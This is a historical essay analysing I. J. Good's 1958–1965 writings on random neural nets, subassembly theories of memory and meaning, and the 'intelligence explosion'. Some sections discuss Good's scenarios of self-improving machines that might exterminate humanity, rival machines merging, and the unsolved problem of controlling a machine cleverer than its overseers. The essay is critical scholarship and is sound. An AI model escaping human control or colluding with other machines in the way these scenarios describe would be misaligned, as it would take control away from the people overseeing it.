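Good drew on Zatocoding, a library indexing system, to suggest why a trained Perceptron might tell squares from circles. Suppose a library keeps a card for each document, with room for 100 holes. If each index term has its own hole, the library can use only 100 terms. In Zatocoding, each term instead has its own random set of holes, say 13, and a clerk punches the sets for all of a document's terms on the same card. To find documents about chess, the librarian pulls every card that has all 13 chess holes. A few of these cards will be for irrelevant documents, because the holes punched for their other terms happen to include all 13.

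Good also gave a formula for the best number of holes. Cards can differ from one another in the largest number of ways when about half of the positions are punched. If a card has *N* positions and carries *r* terms of *n* holes each, a given position stays blank with probability (1 − *n*/*N*)ʳ. Setting this to 1/2 gives

*n* = *N*(1 − 2^(−1/*r*))

which is about 13 for 100 positions and five terms. An irrelevant card then has each chess hole with a probability of about a half, so fewer than one irrelevant card in 8,000 should come out by accident. The random choice of holes saves the librarian from having to work out a code.

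In the brain, neurons would correspond to holes and concepts to index terms. Each neuron could belong to many cell assemblies, and chance overlaps would do little harm if the net was large enough. Good called the two ideas "highly analogous". He also inferred that a brain is most economical when a reasonable proportion of it is active at once, which requires a lot of parallel working. The same idea supports his case for an ultraparallel machine in the 1965 paper, where he objects that keeping most of a machine idle is wasteful. The arithmetic is only weak support here, because with one assembly active at a time, *r* is 1 and the formula would make every assembly half the size of the cortex.

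Good had separate reasons for thinking that real brains are partly random. Even identical twins have different fingerprints, and the cortex is far more complicated than a fingerprint, so much of its fine wiring is presumably random too. He thought randomness could help designers, because a large enough random net would contain every circuit anyone might need, while a planned one may leave some out. Minsky and Selfridge soon attacked this kind of optimism.

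### What to copy from the brain

In the lecture Good called the extent to which designers should imitate living brains "the 64-million dollar question". He listed fifteen properties they might consider copying, from the vast number of neurons to people's ability to undergo psychoanalysis. One was the probable reuse of neurons in many different "sub-assemblies". He did not define the word and seems to have meant only groups of cells. The technical sense, in which a subassembly outlasts the assembly it belongs to, came later.

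Good based further conjectures on some items in the list. The cortex has about 2³² neurons, and he noticed that 32 is also roughly the number of dendrites, or branching input fibers, on each one. He wondered whether a brain grows from one cell by 32 successive divisions, with each cell gaining about one dendrite at every division. If six of these divisions went into the thickness of the cortex, it would be 64 cells thick. This is fairly close to the average of 54 that he calculated from the cortex's volume and measured thickness, but he had chosen six to produce a match.

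Another conjecture is closer to the 1965 paper because it gives a physical reason for a habit of thought. Good held that a simple hypothesis deserves a higher initial probability than a complicated one, but nobody had a satisfactory measure of simplicity. He suggested a brain might not need one. A single idea stays in the mind for about a quarter of a second, long enough for an impulse to go around a loop of neurons 100 or 200 times and perhaps leave a lasting change. An idea simple enough to be present all at once would be strengthened as a whole, while a more complicated one would be strengthened less. People would favor simple explanations because of the way their memories form. Good recommended building the same tendency into machines.

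Good expected an efficient intelligent machine to be a "symbiosis" of a general-purpose computer and nets that were at least partly random. The computer would do the kinds of thinking that people had completely analyzed, and the nets would do the rest. He compared this to the division between the conscious and the unconscious mind. A person can recognize a face without being able to draw it, so a programmer would not know where to begin writing down the method, but a net might learn to recognize faces from examples.

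### "Explosion"

Good describes the explosion at the very end of the lecture, after discussing cost. Once somebody has designed a good enough machine, at a cost of perhaps $100 million, people can set it to designing an even better one, and "at this point an 'explosion' will clearly occur". Machines would take over all the problems of science and technology, and nobody would need to work. The result could be a utopia or the extermination of the human race, depending on how the machines handled it. Good therefore thought it important to give them "the aim of serving human beings".

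This adds the step that was missing in 1951, the machine that designs its successor, but Good had not justified the word "clearly". If each machine were 10% better at design than the one before, but the next 10% were twice as hard to find, every generation would take longer than the last and progress would slow down. To rule this out, Good needed some reason to think that the machines' design ability would grow at least as fast as the difficulty of finding improvements.

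He also predicted that the change would be sudden. He thought a mechanical brain would probably not be much use until it was near "the critical size", so there would be only a short transition between having no very good machine and having a great many exceedingly good ones. "Critical size", like "explosion", recalls a nuclear chain reaction, in which a lump of uranium below a certain size does almost nothing. Good concluded that work on programming ordinary computers was especially important because it would lengthen the transition and give people a chance to adapt.

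Good did not explain how the work would lengthen the transition. Presumably moderately clever programs would come into use years before any net reached the critical size, and people would get used to them. But the machine he expected was half computer, so better programs would also bring the explosion closer. The work would lengthen the transition only if it brought forward the moderately clever machines by more than it brought forward the first machine that could design a better one. By 1965 he was writing that human survival depended on the early construction of an ultraintelligent machine. He could consistently want the change to begin early and to last a long time, but the same research would not always serve both aims.

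### The lizard and the baby

Good's next account appeared in *The Scientist Speculates* (Good, Mayne and Maynard Smith, 1962), a book for a wider audience that collected "partly-baked ideas" on subjects from road accidents to telepathy. Good had proposed a journal of half-baked ideas, and Minsky suggested that a book would be easier to organize. Minsky and Selfridge served as editorial consultants and dealt with many of the American contributions. Good was therefore working with the two leading critics of random nets at about the time they published their criticisms, though there is no sign that either of them vetted Good's essay.

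In *The Social Implications of Artificial Intelligence*, Good put more faith in programming than he had at IBM. He expected the work to grow exponentially for about the next eight years, and mentioned programs that played checkers and proved theorems. Some of the proofs were better than any the programmers would have thought of. One shows that a triangle AOB with two equal sides, OA and OB, also has two equal angles. It compares the triangle with its mirror image, BOA. Their sides match, so their angles do too. The usual schoolbook proof requires an extra line down the middle of the triangle.

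Good mentioned nets only as a fallback, in case programming alone was not enough. In 1958 he had guessed that intelligent machines would ultimately need them, and in the 1965 paper he considered them most likely. His confidence in nets seems to have dipped in between, or he was being careful with a general audience.

If nets did prove necessary, a teacher would train the machine like a baby, at first by demonstration, reward and punishment, and later by talking to it. To judge how hard it would be to build a machine with a baby's latent intelligence, Good looked at evolution. It had taken billions of years to produce a baby, but only about a million of those years were spent in human form. He concluded that the main problem should be to reach the level of a small lizard. A machine with a baby's latent intelligence would then cost many times as much, and a "baby Newton" only a small percentage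 more than that. People could educate the baby Newton, teach it how it was made and ask it to design a larger and far more economical machine. The result would be what Good called an "explosive development in science", far faster than any before it.

The argument uses the time evolution took to produce something as a measure of how hard it would be to engineer. Good had undermined this at IBM, where he called natural evolution "extremely wasteful and blind" and expected people to do better. If evolution is blind, a step may be short for evolution but hard for a designer, or the reverse. The claim that a baby Newton would be cheap has better support, because the physical difference between an exceptional brain and an ordinary one is small. But that does not show how anyone would find the difference.

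Good reported some doubts about scale in his notes. Robert Fairthorne, who worked on information retrieval, had warned him that experiments on small artificial nets might be very misleading about large ones, just as a scale model can mislead an engineer. Good also considered whether a brain above a certain size would be impossible to organize and would become "mentally unbalanced", which might explain why people are not cleverer than they are. He preferred simpler explanations, such as the difficulty of balancing a larger head.

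Good thought it more likely than not that machine intelligence had no ceiling. If there were one, people would have to make do with machines that were "merely fantastically useful" for finding information, translating and writing uninspired poetry. Good's main hope for an explosion would then be to breed human geniuses, who might remove the ceiling. His co-editor Alan Mayne added a different objection in brackets at the end of the essay. Some problems might be so hard that even an excellent artificial intelligence would need a very long time to make progress on them, and human scientists might draw on experiences that nobody could translate into machine language. His example was psychical research, but the objection does not depend on it, because results that also require slow experiments need not grow as fast as intelligence does.

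### One machine under the United Nations

The essay is mainly about how such machines would affect society. Good expected giant strides in medicine every month, followed by overpopulation. He also expected unemployment, caused by robots of modest intelligence that the main machines had designed. The machines would therefore also have to give political and economic advice, if only to deal with the problems they had created. He added that people would be more likely to take the advice if it came from sufficiently impressive boxes.

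Good was more worried about having several machines. They could communicate much faster than a human committee, and if they were linked tightly enough, whether they were one machine or many would be a matter of definition. He thought there should sooner or later be only one of these oracles, under United Nations control, because several might come into conflict. If America and Russia built the first two, the machines could hold a summit conference, perhaps by satellite, and would "presumably" decide to join together. Good wrote "Oracles of the world unite!" and suggested that this might lead to world government.

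The proposal looks less unusual beside others in the anthology. A few pages earlier, Good suggests that the world's rulers should live together in Geneva, in great comfort, until they become a friendly clique. In the next item, Eric Walker proposes giving the oceans to the United Nations. The tone is half joking throughout, but the danger of rival machines was a serious point in 1962, when two hostile powers led the world in technology.

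Good's solution is incomplete. He did not explain how the United Nations would control a machine that was better at politics than its own delegates, or why two machines built to serve rival governments would agree to merge. Machines loyal to their builders would have reason to distrust each other, and a merger of disloyal machines would reassure nobody. In 1958 he had relied on giving the machines the right aim, and in 1962 he turned to an institution. By 1965 he hoped that the first machine would be docile enough to explain how to control it. He did not work out any of these three ideas or explain why he moved from one to the next.

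### Dates and costs

Good put dates on his predictions more readily than most of his colleagues.

| Text | Forecast | Cost |
|---|---|---|
| Philosophy lecture, January 1958 | Striking successes with partly random nets within 20 years | None given |
| IBM lecture, December 1958 | A really useful artificial brain in 20 years, multiplied or divided by 1½ | $100 million for a machine good enough to design a better one |
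| *The Social Implications of Artificial Intelligence*, 1962 | The explosion and its consequences in 1978 | A power of ten in dollars, with a margin of error |
| 1965 paper | An ultraintelligent machine more probable than not within the twentieth century | $100 billion to simulate every neuron, at $10 each |

The amount in the third row is uncertain because the digitized text of the anthology garbles the exponent. Good thought it "cheap at the price" but also high, which he attributed to the size of the cortex. He put the cortex at ten billion neurons, twice the number he had used at IBM and would use again in 1965, with perhaps a hundred dendrites each. He then conceded that he might have overestimated, since electronic parts would be about a million times as fast as neurons and fewer might be enough.

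The IBM forecast gives a range from about 1972 to the end of 1988, with 1978 in the middle. Good and his co-editors received and edited the anthology's contributions during 1961, so when he wrote "1978" he had kept the earlier date rather than the twenty-year interval. He seems to have learned nothing in the meantime that changed his estimate. IEEE Computer Society's *Irving John (Jack) Good* quotes another 1962 statement in which he predicted ten billion pulses a second by 1978 and suggested that a machine of a million units might then be large enough. In the 1965 paper he expected only one billion pulses a second by 1980.

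Good's 1965 forecast of a better-than-even chance by 2000 may be consistent with his best guess at IBM, which was 1978, although it looks like a retreat of more than twenty years. The earlier guess assumed that somebody would build the brain within a hundred years, which he rated only as "odds on", or more likely than not. If he meant 60%, and nearly all of that fell before 2000, the chance of success by the end of the century would be a little under 60%, which is still better than even. The targets also differ, since a useful artificial brain is a lesser goal than a machine that far surpasses everyone.

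The costs are even harder to compare. The $100 billion in the 1965 paper is the cost of imitating a whole brain cell by cell, which Good did not think anyone would pay for. He doubted that more than about £100 million ($280 million at the time) would be available, which is close to his 1958 figure. His estimate of what people might spend had changed much less than his estimate of what a brute-force copy would cost.

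### Los Angeles and New York

The 1965 paper is based on two talks, according to a footnote on its first page. Good gave the first in October 1962, at a conference on the "conceptual aspects of biocommunications" at the Neuropsychiatric Institute of the University of California, Los Angeles. He gave the second in January 1963, in the artificial intelligence sessions of the winter meetings of the Institute of Electrical and Electronics Engineers (IEEE). He was then a consultant to the Communications Research Division of the Institute for Defense Analyses in Princeton, New Jersey. The IEEE Computer Society dates that post to 1962–64.

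No programme for the Los Angeles conference has been found, so it is unclear who else spoke or how much of the paper Good presented. The setting suggests he talked about the brain, but this is only a guess.

More is known about the IEEE sessions because the institute published a volume of papers from them, *Artificial Intelligence* (publication S-142). In the 1965 paper, Good cites two contributions besides his own. R. O. Winder wrote on threshold logic, the study of circuits whose units fire when a weighted sum of their inputs is large enough, and P. Mueller wrote on using nets of artificial neurons to recognize speech. Mueller also told the meeting that a neuron in the human cortex might have as many as 300,000 synapses, far more than the "thousands" in Good's paper. Both worked on units that resemble neurons, so "artificial intelligence" evidently covered nets as well as programs in early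 1963. But these citations may not reflect the balance of the sessions, since Good naturally cited the talks that bore on his own subject.

He also heard a speaker at a technical meeting argue that there is no point in building a machine as intelligent as a person, because people can already make human brains by the usual method. B. V. Bowden had made a similar remark on British television the previous August. Good took this as proof that highly intelligent people can overlook the intelligence explosion. He thought that if a machine of ordinary human ability were possible, one that far surpassed people might cost only twice as much. The speaker at the meeting had dismissed machines of human ability on grounds of cost, apparently without asking what such a machine might do next.

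Good's own contribution to the volume is a twelve-page paper titled "The Relevance of Semantics to the Economical Construction of an Artificial Intelligence". Its argument is probably the one he outlines in the introduction to the 1965 paper, where the same terms recur. There he argues that the machine will be extremely expensive, so its designers must economize. People economize by remembering what a statement meant and forgetting how it was worded, which leaves them less to store and handle. To achieve the same economy in a machine, designers have to consider how it could represent meaning. This reconstruction relies on the later text, and the 1963 version may have differed.

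### The draft and its title

Good finished the first draft in April 1963, three months after the IEEE meeting, but it did not yet have its present title. The bibliography of Campaigne's 1964 address, *Time Is*, lists a paper by Good dated May 1963 and called "The Subassembly Theory of Memory and Meaning", with a second half about "its Relevance to the Economical Construction of an Ultra-Intelligent Machine". This is almost certainly the same work as the draft, because the dates and subject match so closely.

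The second half of that title reworks the title of the IEEE paper, which was about the relevance of semantics to an artificial intelligence. The new title is about the relevance of a theory of memory to an ultraintelligent machine. The word "ultraintelligent" does not occur in the review, the IBM lecture or the 1962 essay, in which Good had used "oracle", "artificial brain" and "artificial intelligence". He had evidently settled on it by May 1963. The phrase "intelligence explosion" does not occur in those three texts either, although both of its words do.

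The draft title also shows that Good saw the paper mainly as a theory, with the machine as its application, which matches the space the published paper gives to each. The published title mentions only the machine. It is not known whether Good or his editors made the change, but "Speculations" was certainly a word he liked, since he had already used it in the titles of his IBM lecture, an IBM report on information retrieval and an essay on clumps.

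Good described the version of May 1964 as only "slightly amended", and the printed text supports this. It still refers to "the recent IEEE meetings", which were recent in April 1963 but sixteen months old when he finished the revision. Four references have numbers such as 78a and 80a, which suggests that he or an editor added them after numbering the rest. One of these, a survey of artificial intelligence and self-organization by the British cyberneticist Gordon Pask, appeared in 1964 in the previous volume of *Advances in Computers*, so Good can hardly have cited it in that form in the original draft. He also updated the details of his own forthcoming work, including his monograph on estimating probabilities.

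## 1965: the argument of the published paper

Good opens the published paper by claiming that human survival depends on the early construction of an ultraintelligent machine, but he does little to support the claim. He says later that such a machine would give the human race a good chance of surviving indefinitely, and that it might solve the social problems it created. The argument he works out in detail starts from the machine's high cost, which he says will force its designers to economize as people do, by storing meanings instead of exact words.

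### A price in keyneses

Good takes his unit of value from C. F. Carter, who had estimated that the economist John Maynard Keynes was worth at least £100 billion to the world. A machine that far surpasses every person must be worth more than Keynes, and Good suggests a "megakeynes", a million times as much, or £10¹⁷. He doubts that anyone would put up more than a "millikeynes", or £100 million. Dividing the cost by the value gives the chance of success that would justify the spending:

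10⁻³ / 10⁶ = 10⁻⁹

or one in a billion. An online transcription from 1999 prints this chance as "108", with a note to check the superscript, but the other two figures are clear.

The calculation assumes that success would be beneficial, but Good says the sign of the machine's value is uncertain because it might make the human race redundant. If the machine were as likely to do a megakeynes of harm as a megakeynes of good, success would be worth nothing on average, and even certain success would not justify the money.

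If the machine is worth £10¹⁷, even a neuron-by-neuron copy of a brain for $100 billion would be a bargain, so the valuation doesn't show that the machine has to be cheap either. Cost matters because $100 billion is more than 350 times what Good expects people to pay.

### Recall is harder than storage

Good estimates that nobody can learn more than ten million statements in a lifetime, and thinks that a machine could already store that many without much difficulty. The hard part is finding the right one, and he writes that human memory "reveals its near magic" in recall. Nerve impulses travel too slowly for a brain to go through its memories one at a time, so he concludes that it searches mostly in parallel.

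He finds further evidence in the statistics of language. Benoit Mandelbrot had explained why a few words are very common and most are rare, and his explanation requires the effort of recalling the *r*th most common word to be roughly proportional to log *r*. Recalling the thousandth word would then take about three times as much effort as recalling the tenth, whereas a search through the words in order would take a hundred times as much. The argument counts against a brain that goes through the words in order, but not against every kind of serial search, because one that halves the number of words left at each step also takes effort proportional to log *r*.

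Good describes a library that would search in parallel. Each document has a circuit that resonates when the customer's index terms match the document's, and every circuit receives the request at once. A master control picks the document whose circuit returns the most energy. If the customer wants more documents, the control disconnects that circuit and repeats the search. It might stop after ten documents, or when their probabilities add up to more than 0.95. Good suggests that Penfield's centrencephalic system is the master control in the brain.

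A machine that works this way needs a huge number of connections, and Good proposes to make them by radio. Each artificial neuron would have a tiny transmitter and receiver with a range much smaller than the machine. Two neurons would be connected if they used nearly the same frequency, and the machine would learn by tuning their frequencies closer together.

### Regeneration

An engineer can keep a signal clean over a long line by replacing each distorted pulse with a fresh one. Good calls this regeneration and extends it to all communication. Noise turns one original signal into a clump of slightly different versions. If the clumps from different signals are far enough apart, the receiver can tell which original a noisy version came from and keep only the original.

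A spoken word is a clump of this kind, since no two people pronounce it the same way. The listener remembers the word but not its exact sound, so there is less to store and process. According to Good, something similar happens with speech sounds, words, sentences and finally meanings. He thinks others may have missed the economic function of meaning because they associate it with the metaphysics of consciousness.

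Making a firm decision at every stage would discard too much information. Suppose a sound is "pear" with probability 0.6 and "bear" with probability 0.4. A listener who stores only "pear" has probably stored the wrong word if the next one is "growled". In what Good calls probabilistic regeneration, the listener keeps both words with their probabilities until later evidence decides between them. This takes more resources than keeping one word but fewer than keeping the whole sound. Good expects a compromise between firm decisions and probabilistic regeneration to work best. He also notes that people often identify a speech sound only after they have identified the word that contains it, so the stages cannot run strictly in order.

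This argument is least secure where Good extends it to meaning. All the possible telegraph pulses are known in advance, and a listener already knows most of the words, but there is no such list of possible thoughts. Good admits that "generation" would be a better term when someone thinks of a new proposition, but he uses "regeneration" anyway.

### Where to keep a meaning

Good considers several ways to represent the meaning of a statement. One is the class of all statements equivalent to it, but this is unwieldy, and equivalence in ordinary language is not strictly transitive. A may mean the same as B for practical purposes, and B the same as C, while A and C differ noticeably. Another way is to choose one standard statement from each class. This would require a language in which every statement has a standard form, and Good thinks inventing one would be extremely difficult, or might take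 an ultraintelligent machine.

Behaviorists defined the meaning of a statement as the responses it produces. Good considers this definition useful for educating a machine, but a designer also has to know what goes on inside the machine.

Good prefers the philosopher John Wisdom's idea that an object is a cow if it has enough of the properties of a cow, though perhaps no single property is essential. In Good's version, each property has a probability, and the object counts as a cow if some function of these probabilities is positive. The definition can be circular, since a brown patch is more likely to be a cow if it has four legs, and a protuberance is more likely to be a leg if it is attached to something like a cow. Good thinks this circularity suits a nervous system, though it would be a fault in a dictionary.

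### The series

When someone tries to remember a name, the clues that come to mind work like index terms. Good therefore uses the same mathematics for memories and documents. For a memory or document D and clues W₁ to Wₘ, the probability of D is given by

log P(D | W₁, …, Wₘ) = log P(D) + Σ I(D : Wᵣ) − Σ I(D, Wᵣ, Wₛ) + …

The first term is the prior, which depends on how often people want D. The next sum has one term for each clue, and the sum after that has an interaction for each pair of clues, which corrects for information the two share. Interactions for groups of three come next, and the signs continue to alternate. In the earlier example of "chess" and "computer", the interaction lowers the total from −0.64 to −2.64, which gives the correct probability of 16%.

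If the series stops after the terms for single clues, it is a weighted sum like the one in a Perceptron's response unit or Samuel's checkers program. Adding terms for pairs takes account of combinations of clues. Good's example is chess, where having two bishops is an advantage in itself.

Good warns against treating a missing word as evidence. A customer who does not mention "chess" has not said that the document has nothing to do with chess. The table of past requests therefore contains only certain totals, and most of its individual entries are unknown. Good proposes to fill them in with the principle of maximum entropy, which he summarizes as assuming "as much statistical independence as one can". In 1963 he had proved that, under a slightly different definition of interaction, this sets the high-order interactions to zero. The proof gives a reason to assume they are zero when data are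 lacking, but no reason to expect that they are.

### 450 million pairs

The series is too large for a conventional computer even if it stops at pairs. Good considers the problem of recalling one word when several others are given, with a vocabulary of 30,000. Each word has a possible association with 29,999 others. Multiplying would count "bus" with "fare" and "fare" with "bus" separately, so the number of pairs is

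30,000 × 29,999 / 2 = 449,985,000

or about 450 million. A computer could store a list of the important associates of each word, but it would have to compare the lists for all the recent words every time it tried to recall something. Good thinks this would be slow.

Good also rejects a net with one artificial neuron for each word. To learn any association quickly, the net would need a fiber in each direction between every pair of words, or about 900 million fibers. He objects that this would be very expensive and that most of the net would be idle at any moment.

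The objection about expense is weak. By Good's figures, the cortex has five billion neurons with thousands of synapses each, or at least five trillion synapses. A net that copied a thousandth of this would have more connections than the one he rejects. His better argument is that recall needs interactions among three or more words as well as between pairs, because words in ordinary language depend heavily on one another. He expects a net that spreads each word over many neurons to handle these larger interactions more flexibly.

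### A thirtieth of the cortex

To estimate how many neurons a word might occupy, Good goes back to the punched cards of his IBM lecture. By the rule he gave there, each of the *m* terms on a card should take up a fraction 1 − 2^(−1/*m*) of the positions. He now chooses 20 for *m*, because the game of twenty questions is reasonably fair, which suggests that about twenty clues are enough to identify something. The fraction is then

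1 − 2^(−1/20) ≈ 0.034

or about a thirtieth. In a cortex of five billion neurons, each word would occupy about 170 million.

Good calls this "not much better than a guess". It also fits poorly with the rest of his theory, because the rule is for cards that are half full, but in a later example he supposes that the active assembly and all the active subassemblies together fill only a fifteenth of the cortex.

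Penfield had found that stimulating a small area of the cortex could stop a patient from recalling part of his vocabulary. This finding neither supports nor contradicts Good's estimate. The words might be stored locally, but Good suggests that stimulation at a special point might instead inhibit a large network.

### What subassemblies add

Good starts from Hebb's cell assembly as Milner had revised it. One assembly dominates the cortex for about half a second and inhibits the rest of it enough that no other assembly becomes very active. The dominant assembly then tires and breaks up. In Good's version, several of its subassemblies remain active for between a second and several minutes, typically about ten seconds.

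Good expects parts of an assembly to stay active longer than the whole because some regions will, by chance, have denser connections than others, and activity should last longer in a dense region. Such a region might tire sooner because it works harder, but Good answers that it will also tend to have stronger synapses. He has no measurements to show which effect would be larger.

Milner had used primed neurons, which are silent but ready to fire, to explain how one thought leads to the next. Good thinks priming may be real too, and warns against "Ockham's lobotomy", the habit of accepting only one explanation for a system as complex as the brain. But he thinks subassemblies are a more natural explanation of the order in which assemblies fire. A subassembly's level of activity could also represent a preconscious estimate of the probability of some property, which would give probabilistic regeneration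 a physical form.

Two ideas are associated, in this theory, if their assemblies have subassemblies in common. The assembly for the word "milk" would share some with the assemblies for its speech sounds and others with the assembly for the taste of milk. If assemblies B and C have just been active, they push assembly A toward firing with a force of

|A.B| + |A.C| − |A.B.C|

where |A.B| is the total strength of the active subassemblies that A and B share, and |A.B.C| is the strength of those common to all three. The last term prevents double counting. Suppose that "bishop" and "board" have just fired. "Chess" shares 8 units of strength with "bishop" and 6 with "board", of which 3 are common to all of them, so the force on "chess" is 8 + 6 − 3 = 11. If "church" shares 9 with "bishop" and none with "board", the force on it is 9, and "chess" fires next.

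This step connects information retrieval to the brain, because the formula has the same form as the retrieval series, with overlaps between assemblies in place of mutual information. But an overlap cannot be negative, while the interaction in the retrieval series can be, so only the retrieval series allows two clues together to exert more force than the sum of their separate forces. For example, "hot" and "dog" each suggest a sausage weakly, but together they suggest it strongly. Good's net could perhaps handle this by forming a separate assembly for the phrase, but the overlaps alone would not be enough.

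He also calculates how many assemblies can have neurons in common. If each occupies a random thirtieth of the cortex, two share about 5.6 million neurons, three share about 185,000 and six share about seven. Seven assemblies will usually share none. The brain could therefore represent interactions among about six ideas. Good does not consider this a serious limit, since statisticians routinely ignore high-order interactions.

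### Reciting pi

Good's most detailed example is the recitation of π by A. C. Aitken and Tom Lehrer, who could both repeat several hundred digits. If a reciter had one assembly for each digit from 0 to 9, and the next digit depended only on the last one, the reciter would go wrong almost at once. The expansion begins 3.14159265358, where the first 5 is followed by a 9, the second by a 3 and the third by an 8.

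If no run of six digits occurs twice in the first 500 digits of pi, any six in a row determine the next. The run 415926, for example, is always followed by 5. Good supposes that each digit's assembly leaves several subassemblies active, and that these stop one after another. If at least one stops at every step, the ones still active indicate how long ago that digit occurred. When the reciter reaches the 6 in 415926, the subassemblies of the six digits are at six different stages of decay, and this combination activates the assembly for 5.

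The theory implies that a person reciting could slow down moderately but would fail once too many subassemblies had stopped. Good notes that the maximum slowdown would reveal how many subassemblies there are and how long they last. This is one of the few specific measurements the paper draws from the theory.

His example is a little too convenient, because the six digits in 415926 are all different, which is true of only about 15% of random six-digit runs. When a digit recurs, its assembly fires again and revives the subassemblies that recorded the earlier occurrence. The reciter would then need traces of more than six digits, or separate assemblies for pairs of digits, which Good thinks a prodigy may well have.

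### The job of the central control

In Milner's theory, neurons inhibit their neighbors. Good pictures the resulting assembly as a three-dimensional fishing net that fills the cortex, with inhibited neurons in the holes. He doubts that enough different assemblies could exist if they all needed this pattern. They would not need it if a central control, the centrencephalic system, regulated activity in the cortex. This system encourages activity when there is little of it. As activity grows, the system sends more inhibitory pulses to the parts of the cortex that are still inactive, which stops the assembly from spreading and keeps all assemblies about the same size.

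Good uses the same mechanism to explain brain rhythms. In dreamless sleep, activity would rise and fall about once every half second, like the slow delta rhythm. He explains the faster alpha rhythm by assuming that visual assemblies last only a fifth of a second. He gives the alpha rhythm as about five cycles per second, but the usual figure is eight to thirteen, so visual assemblies would have to last even less time.

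The control region also has to supply the prior term in the retrieval series, the part that does not depend on any clue. Good first suggests that the strength of the connection from the control region to an assembly represents the logarithm of the assembly's prior probability. Such logarithms are negative, so the brain would have to add a constant to all of them, which would make the calculation unreliable. He therefore slightly prefers another measure of association, the tendency of F to cause E:

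K(E : F) = log [(1 − P(E)) / (1 − P(E | F))]

This measures how much F reduces the chance that E fails to happen. Good illustrates independent causes with a firing squad. If one marksman leaves the victim a 1/2 chance of survival and another leaves a 1/4 chance, together they leave a 1/8 chance. The chances of survival multiply, so their logarithms add, and 1 bit plus 2 bits makes 3 bits. The control region must then contribute −log[1 − P(E)], which is positive and, for small probabilities, almost equal to P(E). The sum of the two forces is −log[1 − P(E | F)], which is largest for the assembly most likely to fire.

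### Learning by small random steps

Hebb's rule strengthens a synapse whenever it helps to fire a cell. With assemblies this large, most synapses would soon reach full strength and the assemblies would be indistinguishable. Good gives each synapse only a few possible strengths and makes the changes random. A synapse that contributes to firing or inhibiting a neuron has a small probability of moving up one step. If it goes unused for a certain time, it has a small probability of moving down one step. The stronger a synapse is, the less likely it is to move up and the more likely to move down.

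If a million synapses help an assembly to fire, and each has one chance in a thousand of getting stronger, about a thousand of them do, and the other 999,000 keep the strengths they acquired from earlier experience. Good argues that if every synapse changed every time, the strengths would vary too quickly to be useful unless only a very small fraction of the machine were active at once, which would waste expensive equipment.

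The rule accounts for some familiar features of memory. When someone recalls an event often, the main connections grow stronger, but some weaker ones still decay and detach from the rest, so the memory becomes vivid but stereotyped. Good also uses his theory to divide memory into five kinds, a classification he calls conjectural.

| Memory | Duration | Physical form |
|---|---|---|
| Immediate | About half a second | The active assembly |
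| Very short-term | Up to 10 seconds, perhaps several minutes | Active subassemblies |
| Short-term | From 10 seconds or 10 minutes to about a day | Primed neurons |
| Medium-term | From a day to a month before age 30, or to a week after age 50 | Synaptic strengths with little decay |
| Long-term | From a month to a hundred years | Synaptic strengths with loss of detail |

In the third row, Good uses Milner's idea of priming but needs it to last up to a day, whereas Milner thought it fades in seconds.

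The machine also has to form concepts that nobody has taught it. Good points out that people see the connection between "ferry" and "fare" even if they have never met the two words together, because a ferry resembles a bus. Uttley's machines could not make this connection, since they only counted how often things occurred together. In Good's net, an active assembly slightly excites its close associates, and these excite theirs. The assemblies for a clump of vehicles may then all be weakly active at once, which gradually makes a new assembly representing them all more likely to form. A person would experience this as a flash of inspiration. Good says that making sure this mechanism works is one of the most vital problems in designing the machine, but he does not solve it.

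### A formula for meaning

The theory lets Good say what a statement means to a particular listener. The statement sets off a series of assemblies, which leave subassemblies behind, and these make some later thoughts more likely and others less likely. The meaning of a statement S is the set of all values of

log [P(A | H, G, S) / P(A | H, G, not-S)]

where A is an assembly that might fire next, H is the series that has just fired, and G is the listener's frame of mind. The top line assumes that someone the listener trusts has said S, and the bottom line that the same person has said S is false.

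Suppose a friend says that it is raining. The probability that the listener's next thought is of an umbrella is 0.2, but it would have been 0.05 if the friend had said that it was not raining. The ratio is 4, so the value for "umbrella" is 2 bits. If the probabilities for "picnic" are 0.01 and 0.04, its value is −2 bits. The full meaning includes a value for every possible next thought, after every possible series, in every frame of mind. "It is not raining" has the same values with the signs reversed.

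Good distinguishes a statement's meaning from its effectiveness, which compares being told S with being told nothing. If a friend says it is raining to a listener who is already standing in the rain, the listener learns nothing and the effectiveness is zero, but the sentence's meaning is unchanged.

The formula is hard to apply to statements that nobody could doubt. To find the meaning of "two and two make four", one would have to know what the listener would think next after a trusted friend denied it, but the listener would more likely stop trusting the friend. The formula also counts private associations as part of meaning, so if a sentence always reminds someone of a childhood holiday, the holiday is part of what it means to that person. Good accepts this because he set out to describe subjective meaning. For literal meaning, he suggests restricting the calculation to literal-minded people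 and robots.

Nobody could measure all these probabilities, and Good offers the formula only as "a reasonable first approximation". He uses it to show that a meaning could be something physical, namely the subassemblies that a statement leaves active.

### A hundred ways to say the same thing

Good then returns to the economy of storing meanings rather than wordings. If each proposition can be worded in a hundred ways, a brain that represents every wording separately needs a hundred times as much storage for propositions as one that stores only their meanings. It also needs 100 × 100 = 10,000 associations to connect two propositions, because it has to connect each wording of the first with each wording of the second, while a brain that stores only the meanings needs one association.

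The saving on associations matters much more than the saving on storage. Good considers storage fairly cheap, and even suggests that the machine could record all its experiences on photographic film. He finds recall more difficult, and it depends on associations.

Good says the number 100 is a pure guess, and any error in it is squared in the result. A more serious problem is that he compares storing meanings only with storing every wording. A machine that converted each statement to one standard wording would save just as much. The calculation therefore shows that a machine should have a single representation of each proposition, but it gives no reason to prefer cell assemblies to any other kind. Good prefers them because nobody knows how to design the standard language, whereas a net might learn the meanings of words through reward and punishment, as he thinks a child does. He offers his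 theory of assemblies as "at least intuitive justification" for this belief.

### Could the assemblies coexist?

The paper reports no simulation or experiment that tests the subassembly theory. Good does not cite the IBM simulation of cell assemblies, which he had mentioned in his IBM lecture. He says the theory needs quantitative work and experiments that could improve, prove or disprove it, and that the experiments will be laborious and expensive.

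Good is most explicit about a gap in the mathematics. He asks for theorems showing that a very large number of distinct assemblies could exist in one cortex under reasonable assumptions. The difficulty is that the assemblies would overlap heavily. With his figures of 30,000 words, each occupying a random thirtieth of the neurons, every neuron would belong to about 1,000 words, and any two neurons would belong together to about 33. A synapse between them could grow stronger whenever the person used any of those 33 words. Nearly every excitatory synapse would be in this position, so only the pattern of many small differences in synaptic strength could distinguish one word from another. Good does not show that these differences would be large enough to keep one word from setting off another.

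If mathematics fails, Good suggests building a net of artificial neurons. He thinks the thinness of the cortex may be important, and proposes a sheet of 50 by 10,000 by 10,000 neurons, or five billion in total, though he would start with smaller sheets.

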